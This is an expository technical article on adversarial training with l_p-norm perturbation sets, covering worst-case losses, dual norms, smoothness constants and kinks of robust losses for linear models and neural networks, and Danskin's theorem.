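# Adversarial training with l_p-norm perturbation sets and the smoothness of robust losses

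## Norm balls, the worst-case loss and the constants that measure smoothness

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters until the error on the training examples is low. Before each adjustment, adversarial training searches near every example for the input on which the current model does worst, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the error there. The technique grew out of work on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014.

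In the best-known illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted every number in the encoded image up or down by 0.007, choosing for each the direction that raised the network's error. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The two pictures look the same to a human. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

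No single number in that picture changed much. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the model's error to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model sums n inputs using weights of average magnitude m. If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. The way we measure the size of a change therefore matters a great deal.

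### Three balls and their customary radii

An image reaches the classifier as a list of d numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, which an adversary adds to the image. Its $\ell_p$ norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

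The $l_p$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and the ordinary Euclidean length when p = 2. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest absolute change to any one value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The perturbation set contains every change δ that the adversary may make, here all δ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where ε is the radius. Mathematicians call this set a ball, though it is round only for p = 2. For an image with d colour values, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a d-dimensional cube. Every value may change by up to ε at the same time, and at each of the $2^d$ corners every value has changed by exactly ε. The $\ell_1$ ball is the d-dimensional version of an octahedron. At each of its 2d corners, one value has changed by ε and the others are unchanged, so the extreme changes are sparse. The $\ell_2$ ball has no corners, and it allows either a fairly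 large change to one value or a faint change spread over the whole image.

Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so the real perturbation set is the part of the ball for which x + δ lies in the box $[0,1]^d$. For a small $\ell_\infty$ ball, the box rules out only some changes to values already near 0 or 1. For an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 12, it cuts off every corner, since no value can move by more than 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) worked out which change in the trimmed set raises a linear function the most. The best change would alter a single value if there were no box, but on a uniformly random image the box raises this to more than 2ε values on average, or about 25 of the 3,072 when ε = 12, because a random value has on average only half the range left to move in. Earlier attacks had handled the box only approximately, so researchers had overestimated how robust their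 models were to $\ell_1$ changes.

The radii are conventions. Croce and Hein describe 8/255 as standard for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and take 12 for $\ell_1$ from earlier work. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at radius 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$. It has no $\ell_1$ ranking, so the radius of 12 is a convention based only on its use in individual papers.

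These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the data and the scale of the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25 on MNIST's handwritten digits. This is eight times the CIFAR-10 radius, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white.

To compare balls across norms, it helps to ask how long a change each one can hold. The largest Euclidean length of any δ in an $\ell_p$ ball is

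$$\epsilon\, d^{\,\max(0,\;1/2-1/p)}.$$

For p up to 2, the largest $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation δ in the $\ell_p$ ball of radius ε is ε. For larger p, the longest δ has entries that all have the same absolute value, and its length is $\varepsilon d^{1/2-1/p}$, where d is the input dimension. At p = ∞ the factor multiplying ε is √d, which is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). A corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ radius. Its $\ell_1$ length is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4, which is about eight times the usual $\ell_1$ radius.

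The $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 is not contained in the cube, because it includes changes that move one colour value by half its range, sixteen times what the cube allows.

| CIFAR-10 perturbation set | Most that one value can move | Largest equal shift to all 3,072 values | Largest $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
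| $\ell_1$, radius 12 | 1 (the full range) | 1/255 | 3.46 within the box, 12 without it |

Equal radii in different norms are not comparable. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is the usual test on CIFAR-10, but an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5 would let the adversary turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Even within the same norm, a smaller radius can allow a longer change when the images have more dimensions. ImageNet's $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 is half of CIFAR-10's 8/255, but an ImageNet image at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a corner of its $\ell_\infty$ ball has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1, longer than the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

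### The worst-case loss

Write $f(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with correct label y. This is the clean loss: a number that is small when the model gives the right answer confidently and large when it doesn't. The robust loss is the largest value that the clean loss takes over the perturbation set,

$$f_\epsilon(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} f(\theta; x+\delta, y),$$

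and adversarial training looks for the parameters that make its average over N training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f_\epsilon(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The maximisation over δ is the inner problem and the minimisation over θ is the outer problem. At ε = 0 the inner problem disappears and ordinary training is left. (For images, the maximum runs only over those δ that keep x + δ inside the box.)

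The min-max formula goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in the middle of the twentieth century that a decision should be judged by its worst outcome. Robust optimisation developed this idea by confining uncertain data to a stated set and choosing the decision that does best against the worst member of that set. Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski set out the theory in their 2009 book *Robust Optimization*. Machine learning researchers came to the formula through experiments. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would push an image into a chosen class without leaving the pixel range, and got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They also tried training on such images, but the search was too slow to be practical. Goodfellow and colleagues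 replaced the search with one step, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f)$, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and trained on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. Then, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote down the min-max problem above, with an average over the data distribution in place of the training set. They observed that existing attacks were all attempts to solve the inner problem and that existing adversarial training was an attempt to solve the outer one. Their method approximates the inner maximum with many small steps and trains on the perturbed inputs alone.

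Adversarial training uses the maximum loss over the perturbation set because averaging over random perturbations, though it takes much less computation, can leave a network vulnerable to worst-case ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random perturbations on MNIST, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.25. FGSM made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits. This error rate was 86.2% after training with a random shift of plus or minus 0.25 at every pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform random noise in the same range, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. Random noise doesn't tend to align with the directions that most affect the model's output, so in high dimensions a network can classify correctly in almost all of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a cube, and still fail badly near a few of its corners.

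Mądry and colleagues stress that taking the maximum loss over the perturbation set gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the robust loss at an example is small enough, no perturbation in the set can change the network's prediction. The guarantee requires the true maximum, which cannot usually be computed for a neural network. An attack only finds some δ in the set, and the loss at that δ is a lower bound on the robust loss.

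The same gap affects how researchers score models. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated norm and radius. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, and for years many published defences owed their scores to weak attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the attacker does not need to tune. Two are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves back into the perturbation set after each one. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. An input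 counts towards robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and RobustBench uses it to rank models. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, while the best adversarially trained entry has 73.71% robust accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on accuracy under a perfect attack, so the maintainers also accept results from stronger attacks on individual models.

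### Lipschitz constants, smoothness constants and the size of a step

Gradient descent is used for the outer problem. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss at the current parameters and takes a step of size α in the opposite direction. Too small an α wastes time, and two constants determine how large α can be before the loss goes up.

Take any function F of the parameters. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its value to the change in its argument, or in other words the smallest K for which

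$$|F(\theta_1)-F(\theta_2)| \le K\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

holds for every pair of points. (A norm without a subscript is the Euclidean one.) The smoothness constant is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the smallest L for which

$$\|\nabla F(\theta_1)-\nabla F(\theta_2)\| \le L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

K limits how steep the function can be, and L limits how quickly its slope can change. In optimisation, a function is smooth if L is finite. A function can have a finite L without a finite K, and vice versa. The function θ² is smooth but has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper. The function |θ| has Lipschitz constant 1 but is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

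If F has smoothness constant L, then for any two points

$$F(\theta') \le F(\theta) + \nabla F(\theta)^\top(\theta'-\theta) + \frac{L}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

This is the descent lemma. The first two terms on the right are the linear prediction from θ, and the third is the most by which the loss at θ' can exceed that prediction. A fraction t of the way along the straight line from θ to θ', the gradient differs from its value at θ by at most $Lt\|\theta'-\theta\|$. The average of t along the line is one half, which gives the factor L/2.

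Now let θ' be the result of one gradient step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$. Substituting,

$$F(\theta') \le F(\theta) - \alpha\Big(1-\frac{\alpha L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2.$$

The bracket is positive whenever α is below 2/L, so every such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at α = 1/L, where it equals $\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2/(2L)$.

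The threshold is tight. For example, F(θ) = 2θ² has L = 4 and hence a threshold of 0.5. From θ = 1, where the loss is 2, a step size of 0.4 leads to θ = −0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.72. A step size of 0.5 leads to θ = −1, where the loss is again 2. A step size of 0.6 leads to θ = −1.4 and raises the loss to 3.92, and the next step raises it further.

For the loss |θ|, there is no step-size threshold below which gradient descent with a fixed step is guaranteed to converge. For example, at θ = 0.03 the slope is 1, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ to −0.07, where the loss is higher. The slope there is −1, so the next step returns θ to 0.03, and the iterates alternate between these two points forever. A smaller fixed step only makes the oscillation smaller, because the slope's magnitude stays at 1 however close θ is to the minimum.

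*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) adds two facts that make L more useful in practice. First, where second derivatives exist, L is at least as large as the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, so measuring the sharpness gives a lower bound on L. Second, for gradient descent, L only has to be finite on the region where the loss is no higher than at the start, provided that region is bounded.

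For the clean loss, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, assume three finite constants. With the label left out of the notation, they are

$$|f(\theta_1;x)-f(\theta_2;x)| \le L_\theta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|,$$

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1;x)-\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2;x)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|,$$

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_1)-\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_2)\| \le L_{\theta x}\,\|x_1-x_2\|_p.$$

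The smoothness assumption is an idealisation. It suits networks built from sigmoid or tanh units, but the slope of the most popular unit, the ReLU, jumps at zero. For many real networks, then, even the clean loss is not strictly smooth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their conclusions still apply to such networks.

Ordinary training keeps the inputs fixed, so the descent lemma needs only $L_{\theta\theta}$, and any full gradient step with a step size below $2/L_{\theta\theta}$ lowers the average clean loss. The third constant, $L_{\theta x}$, measures how much the parameter gradient changes when the input changes. It depends on the norm used for the input, and for CIFAR-10 the $\ell_\infty$ version can be up to 55.4 times the $\ell_2$ version, the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$ as before. This constant matters in adversarial training, where the inputs change because the worst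 $\delta$ for one set of parameters need not be the worst for the next. The step size then has to suit the robust loss, so we need to know whether that loss has a finite smoothness constant and how the answer depends on the norm and the radius.

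## Linear models, where the worst case has a formula

For a linear model we can answer both questions exactly, because the worst perturbation has a formula. The model's parameters θ are d weights, one per input value, and its output on x is the score θ·x. Labels y are +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of the score. The margin yθ·x is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the score by θ·δ, so the inner problem reduces to finding how large θ·δ can get when $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$.

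### The dual norm and the two robust losses

The dual norm of $\ell_p$ is the $\ell_q$ norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So $\ell_\infty$ pairs with $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ pairs with itself. Hölder's inequality bounds θ·δ by $\|\theta\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, and for every θ some δ reaches the bound. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\theta\cdot\delta = \epsilon\|\theta\|_q.$$

In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the best δ is ε sign(θ). Its effect is $\epsilon\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which is the εmn in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. In the $\ell_2$ ball, the best δ points along θ. In the $\ell_1$ ball, it uses the whole radius to change the one input value whose weight is largest in magnitude.

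Logistic regression uses the clean loss log(1 + exp(−yθ·x)), which falls as the margin grows. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by the full $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so the robust loss is

$$f_\epsilon(\theta;x,y)=\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,\theta\cdot x+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q)\big).$$

For the squared loss (θ·x − y)², the adversary pushes the score further from y, in whichever direction the error already points:

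$$f_\epsilon(\theta;x,y)=\big(|\theta\cdot x-y|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the formula for any convex loss of the score in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. The perturbed score can lie anywhere within $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ of the original, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at the two ends. The formulas in this section assume that the adversary can use the full ball. If the inputs must also stay in a box, as pixel values must, the adversary has fewer options and the formulas become upper bounds.

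The adversary perturbs each example separately, so the training loss is an average of these per-example terms. The literature contains a different formula. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, merge the N examples into one norm. Write $r_i=\theta\cdot x_i-y_i$ for the residuals and r for the list of them. Their Proposition 4.1 puts the total robust squared loss at

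$$\big(\|r\|_2+\sqrt N\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\quad\text{whereas the per-example formula gives}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

If we expand both, they differ only in the cross term, where the merged version has $\sqrt N\|r\|_2$ in place of $\sum_i|r_i|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the merged version is never smaller, and for nonzero ε and θ it equals the true value only when all residuals have the same absolute value. With residuals 1 and 0 and $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q=1$, the true value is 5 and the merged formula gives about 5.83. The last step of the proof is wrong because it uses one perturbation to make several inequalities tight, but one of them requires shifts proportional to the residuals and another requires shifts of equal size.

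### Why the norm is not an added penalty

Statisticians often add a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss, which they call regularisation. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the mean squared error, and the Lasso adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The robust squared loss looks similar. Expanding its average over the training set gives

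$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\cdot\frac1N\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2.$$

The middle term causes the difficulty because its multiplier is proportional to the average residual and shrinks as the fit improves, whereas the Lasso multiplies its norm by a fixed λ.

Sometimes this hardly matters. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and the Lasso trace out almost the same weights as ε and λ vary. They also give conditions for an exact match. Suppose the targets are positive, each input variable averages zero, and the weights are small enough that every prediction stays below its target. Then the average residual equals the average target regardless of the weights, so the middle term is an ordinary penalty.

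Adversarial training and ridge regression behave quite differently when there are more weights than examples. Take a single example with $\|x\|_2=1$ and y = 1, and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius ε. The best θ is αx for some α between 0 and 1, and its robust loss is (1 − α + εα)². If ε < 1, this loss decreases until α = 1, so the model fits the example perfectly. If ε > 1, the best choice is α = 0. Ridge regression instead picks α = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases gradually toward 0 as λ grows and is below 1 for every positive λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that, when the training inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training returns the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm up to a threshold radius, which they show how to compute. In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly as the radius shrank past that threshold.

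The logistic loss has the same property. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f_\epsilon=s\,\big(-y\,x+\epsilon\nabla\|\theta\|_q\big),\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+\exp(y\,\theta\cdot x-\epsilon\|\theta\|_q)},$$

so each example multiplies the norm's pull by its own s, which is near zero once the model classifies the worst perturbed input confidently. Suppose some θ gives every example a margin above $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$. Scaling θ up then drives the robust loss towards zero, and no finite θ minimises it. Adding $\lambda\|\theta\|_q$ to the clean loss would always produce a finite minimiser. (Gradient descent on such data keeps lengthening θ while its direction approaches the one with the largest robust margin, as Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove for $\ell_\infty$.)

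There are nevertheless well-known theorems that equate robustness with an added penalty. They use a different perturbation set, in which the adversary has a budget to spread across the examples. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary disturb each feature separately. Feature j's changes, listed over all N examples, may have Euclidean length up to $c_j$. The adversary can then line up every feature's disturbance with the residual list, so that the lengths simply add, and the worst case of $\|r\|_2$ is exactly

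$$\|r\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\theta_j|.$$

With equal $c_j$, minimising this is equivalent to the Lasso for a suitable λ. If the adversary instead has one Euclidean budget of $\sqrt N\,\epsilon$ for the whole data matrix, the worst case is $\|r\|_2+\sqrt N\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$. The merged formula of Xiao and colleagues for p = 2 is the square of this expression, so it is correct for an adversary who can divide the budget unevenly among examples.

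The same authors treat classification. A support vector machine fits a linear classifier with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yθ·x) and usually a norm penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, show that the penalty $c\|\theta\|_q$ is equivalent to an adversary whose perturbations have $\ell_p$ norms summing to at most c over the whole training set, provided no linear classifier gets every example right. In that case there is always a misclassified example, where the hinge loss rises one for one as the margin falls. The adversary can spend all of c there and add $c\|\theta\|_q$ to the total, and no other plan does better. Adversarial training instead gives every example its own ball, and the total becomes

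$$\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big).$$

The norm now appears once for every example whose margin is below $1+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, and not at all for the rest.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, show that in linear regression, if g measures the size of the residual vector, the worst-case loss equals g plus a penalty λh(θ) when the adversary may add to the data any matrix Δ such that g(Δθ) ≤ λh(θ) for every θ. They stress that this equivalence fails in general for other perturbation sets.

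### Where the gradient jumps

A kink is a parameter value at which the gradient of the robust loss jumps. In the gradient formula above, s is continuous and never zero, so the robust logistic loss has a kink exactly where the gradient of $\|\theta\|_q$ jumps.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm | Kinks | Gradient of the dual norm away from θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\sum_j\lvert\theta_j\rvert$ | wherever any weight is zero | constant between kinks |
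| $\ell_p$, 2 < p < ∞ | $\ell_q$, 1 < q < 2 | θ = 0 only | continuous, but not locally Lipschitz where a weight is zero |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | θ = 0 only | locally Lipschitz |
| $\ell_p$, 1 < p < 2 | $\ell_q$, q > 2 | θ = 0 only | locally Lipschitz |
| $\ell_1$ | $\max_j\lvert\theta_j\rvert$ | wherever weights tie for the largest size | constant between kinks |

For $\ell_1$ perturbations, Xiao and colleagues list every point where two weights have equal absolute value as a kink. This is correct in two dimensions, but with more weights, a kink occurs only when the tied weights have the largest absolute value. For example, θ = (3, 1, 1) is not a kink.

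The intermediate norms need a short calculation. Away from the origin, the j-th component of the gradient of $\|\theta\|_q$ is

$$\mathrm{sign}(\theta_j)\left(\frac{|\theta_j|}{\|\theta\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

When p is between 1 and 2, the exponent q − 1 is at least 1 and the component changes at a bounded rate. Differentiating once more shows that the gradient's local Lipschitz constant is at most $(q-1)/\|\theta\|_q$, which grows without limit as p approaches 1, where the kinks of the $\ell_1$ case appear. When p is above 2, the exponent is below 1, and a power below 1 has infinite slope at zero. The gradient is still continuous, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant near a zero weight. For example, when p = 4 the exponent is 1/3. Moving the second weight of θ = (1, 0) to 0.001 changes the second component by about 0.1, or 100 times the distance moved. Moving it to 0.000001 changes the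 component by about 0.01, or 10,000 times the distance.

The squared loss has the kinks in the table and a further set of its own, where the model fits an example exactly. At these points the worst-case perturbation reverses direction, and the gradient of that example's loss jumps by $4\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\,x$. Below the threshold radius of Ribeiro and colleagues, adversarial training fits all N examples exactly, so the minimiser lies on N of these kinks at once.

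Kanai and colleagues turn the geometry into smoothness constants for the logistic loss. Between two parameter values, the gradient of the robust loss changes for two reasons. The weights have moved, which accounts for at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ times the distance, and the worst input has moved, which accounts for at most $L_{\theta x}$ times the distance that it moved. Under $\ell_2$ the worst input is $x-y\epsilon\,\theta/\|\theta\|_2$. Lengthening θ leaves this point where it is, and turning θ moves it around a sphere at a rate of at most $\epsilon/\|\theta\|_2$. On a bounded region where $\|\theta\|_2\ge\theta_{\min}>0$, the robust loss therefore has smoothness constant at most

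$$L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{\epsilon L_{\theta x}}{\theta_{\min}}.$$

The bound is finite, but it grows as the region gets closer to the origin. With ε = 0.25, the worst input can move at a rate of 0.25 per unit change in θ when θ has length 1, and 25 when θ has length 0.01.

Under $\ell_\infty$ the worst input is x − yε sign(θ), a corner of the cube. It doesn't move while no weight changes sign, and Kanai and colleagues find that the robust loss then keeps the constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ of clean training. When a weight changes sign, however small the change in θ, the worst input jumps a distance of 2ε to another corner, so no finite smoothness constant holds across the sign change. The $\ell_\infty$ loss therefore has a better guarantee than the $\ell_2$ loss only within each of the $2^d$ regions where the signs of the d weights are constant.

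A small example shows the size of the effect. Take x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.25, and let θ = (1, θ₂) with θ₂ near zero. At θ₂ = 0 all three dual norms equal 1, so the worst-case margin is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 in each case and s = 1/(1 + e^0.75) ≈ 0.321. Under $\ell_\infty$, the second coordinate of the gradient is

$$s\,\big(-0.5+0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_2)\big),$$

which jumps from about −0.241 to about −0.080 as θ₂ crosses zero from below. Under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ it passes smoothly through −0.160.

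| Second gradient coordinate | θ₂ = −0.01 | θ₂ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | −0.135 | −0.134 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.25 | −0.242 | −0.080 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.25 | −0.162 | −0.159 |
| $\ell_1$, radius 0.25 | −0.161 | −0.160 |

The $\ell_1$ loss has its kink on the diagonal instead. As θ crosses the diagonal at (1, 1), the adversary switches from attacking the first value to attacking the second, and the gradient jumps from about (−0.167, −0.111) to about (−0.223, −0.056). The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ losses are smooth there.

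With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, minimisers tend to lie on kinks, so training often meets them even though they occupy a vanishing fraction of parameter space. In the example, the slope in θ₂ is negative on both sides of zero, and gradient descent passes straight through. If we raise ε to 0.6, the slopes at θ₂ = 0 become −0.441 on the left and +0.040 on the right. Zero is then the best value of θ₂ for that θ₁, and a fixed step size makes θ₂ hop back and forth across it, as happens with |θ|. Over a whole training set, weight j is zero at the minimum whenever the average of $y_ix_{ij}$, with each example weighted by its s, is at most ε in absolute value. The model therefore drops a feature if the adversary can cancel its average evidence for the label. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same sparsity in regression.

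### When the radius leaves nothing to learn

If the adversary can cancel every feature in this way, the whole weight vector becomes zero. Liu and colleagues plot a one-dimensional case with x = 1 and clean loss log(1 + exp(θ)), so the label is −1 and a good model has negative θ. The robust loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)), with slope (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. At ε = 0.6 these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the loss still falls as θ becomes more negative. At ε = 1.2 they are −0.1 and 1.1, so θ = 0 is the minimum. The adversary can now move the input past zero, so any nonzero weight increases the loss.

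The general condition for logistic regression without a bias term (a constant added to the score) is just as simple. At θ = 0 every example has s = 1/2. If we step away from zero in a direction v, the average robust loss starts to change at the rate

$$\tfrac12\big(-m\cdot v+\epsilon\|v\|_q\big),\qquad m=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i.$$

The robust loss is convex in θ, being a maximum of convex functions, so θ = 0 minimises it exactly when this rate is nonnegative for every v. That means m·v never exceeds $\epsilon\|v\|_q$, and by duality once more this is the condition

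$$\|m\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

For the single example x = (1, 0.5), the critical radius is 1 under $\ell_\infty$, 1.12 under $\ell_2$ and 1.5 under $\ell_1$. The squared loss with labels ±1 has the same critical radius, because Ribeiro and colleagues' condition, $\epsilon\ge\|\sum_iy_ix_i\|_p/\sum_i|y_i|$, reduces to the one used here.

If the two classes are equally common, m is half the difference between their average inputs. Learning stops once the radius reaches half the $\ell_p$ distance between the class averages, because the adversary can then make the two averages equal. This never happens on data that some linear model can classify robustly. If every margin $y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ exceeds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so does their average m·θ, and hence $\|m\|_p>\epsilon$. A bias term would let the model learn which class is more common but would not help it use x.

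Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues extends the collapse to three or more classes, where the model has one weight vector $w_k$ per class and predicts the class with the highest score. They prove that the set of directions in which the origin is the best point grows with ε. They also state that beyond some finite radius this set includes every direction, which leaves a constant classifier that gives all K classes probability 1/K. Their proof gives a formula for that radius, but its value grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero, so it does not give a single radius that works for all weights.

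The slope at the origin does supply one. For K equally common classes with average inputs $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, the same calculation as before shows that zero weights minimise the robust loss exactly when some point c satisfies

$$\|\mu_k-c\|_p\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every class }k.$$

So the model learns nothing if and only if some $\ell_p$ ball of radius ε contains all the class averages. With two classes, the best centre is the midpoint between the averages, which gives the half-distance rule again.

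## What taking the maximum does to the gradient of a neural network's loss

A neural network's worst perturbation has no formula, so we can't write down the robust loss and differentiate it. In practice, adversarial training searches for a perturbation δ, holds it fixed, computes the ordinary gradient with respect to the parameters θ at x + δ, and takes a step. This leaves out the dependence of the worst δ on θ. A theorem from the 1960s gives conditions under which the result is still the correct gradient of the robust loss.

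### Danskin's theorem

Take one training example, and suppose that the parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x+\delta)$ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. Let S(θ) be the set of all worst perturbations at θ, meaning every δ in the ball at which the loss reaches its maximum. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which the robust loss changes as θ moves in a direction v:

$$D_vf_\epsilon(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S(\theta)} v\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x+\delta).$$

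A small step in θ changes the loss at every perturbation by a small amount. Perturbations whose loss was well below the maximum stay below it, so the new maximum lies at or near the old maximum whose loss rises fastest during the step.

If there is only one worst perturbation δ*, the right-hand side is $v\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x+\delta^*)$ for every v. The gradient of the robust loss is then the gradient of the clean loss at the perturbed input, with δ* held fixed. For logistic regression, differentiating the explicit robust loss gives the same gradient.

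More generally, the robust loss is differentiable at θ exactly when all the worst perturbations give the same parameter gradient, and otherwise it has a kink at θ.

Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions because ReLU units make the clean loss non-differentiable in places and the perturbation used may not be optimal. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses that are only locally Lipschitz, but this version still requires an optimal perturbation. The paper also gives an example in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen perturbation is zero, so gradient descent stops.

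Practical attacks also do not find the exact maximum, so Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. The paper relies instead on the good results of adversarial training in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly justify using the gradient by arguing that if an attack finds a local maximum, the theorem applies to a smaller region where that point is the true maximum. The gradient is then correct for an adversary confined to that region. But a step that lowers the loss at that perturbation may still leave a worse one elsewhere in the ball.

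### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also drew a corollary from the theorem that whenever the parameter gradient at a worst perturbation is nonzero, its negative is a descent direction for the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when there are several worst perturbations, because a step in that direction can increase the robust loss however small the step is.

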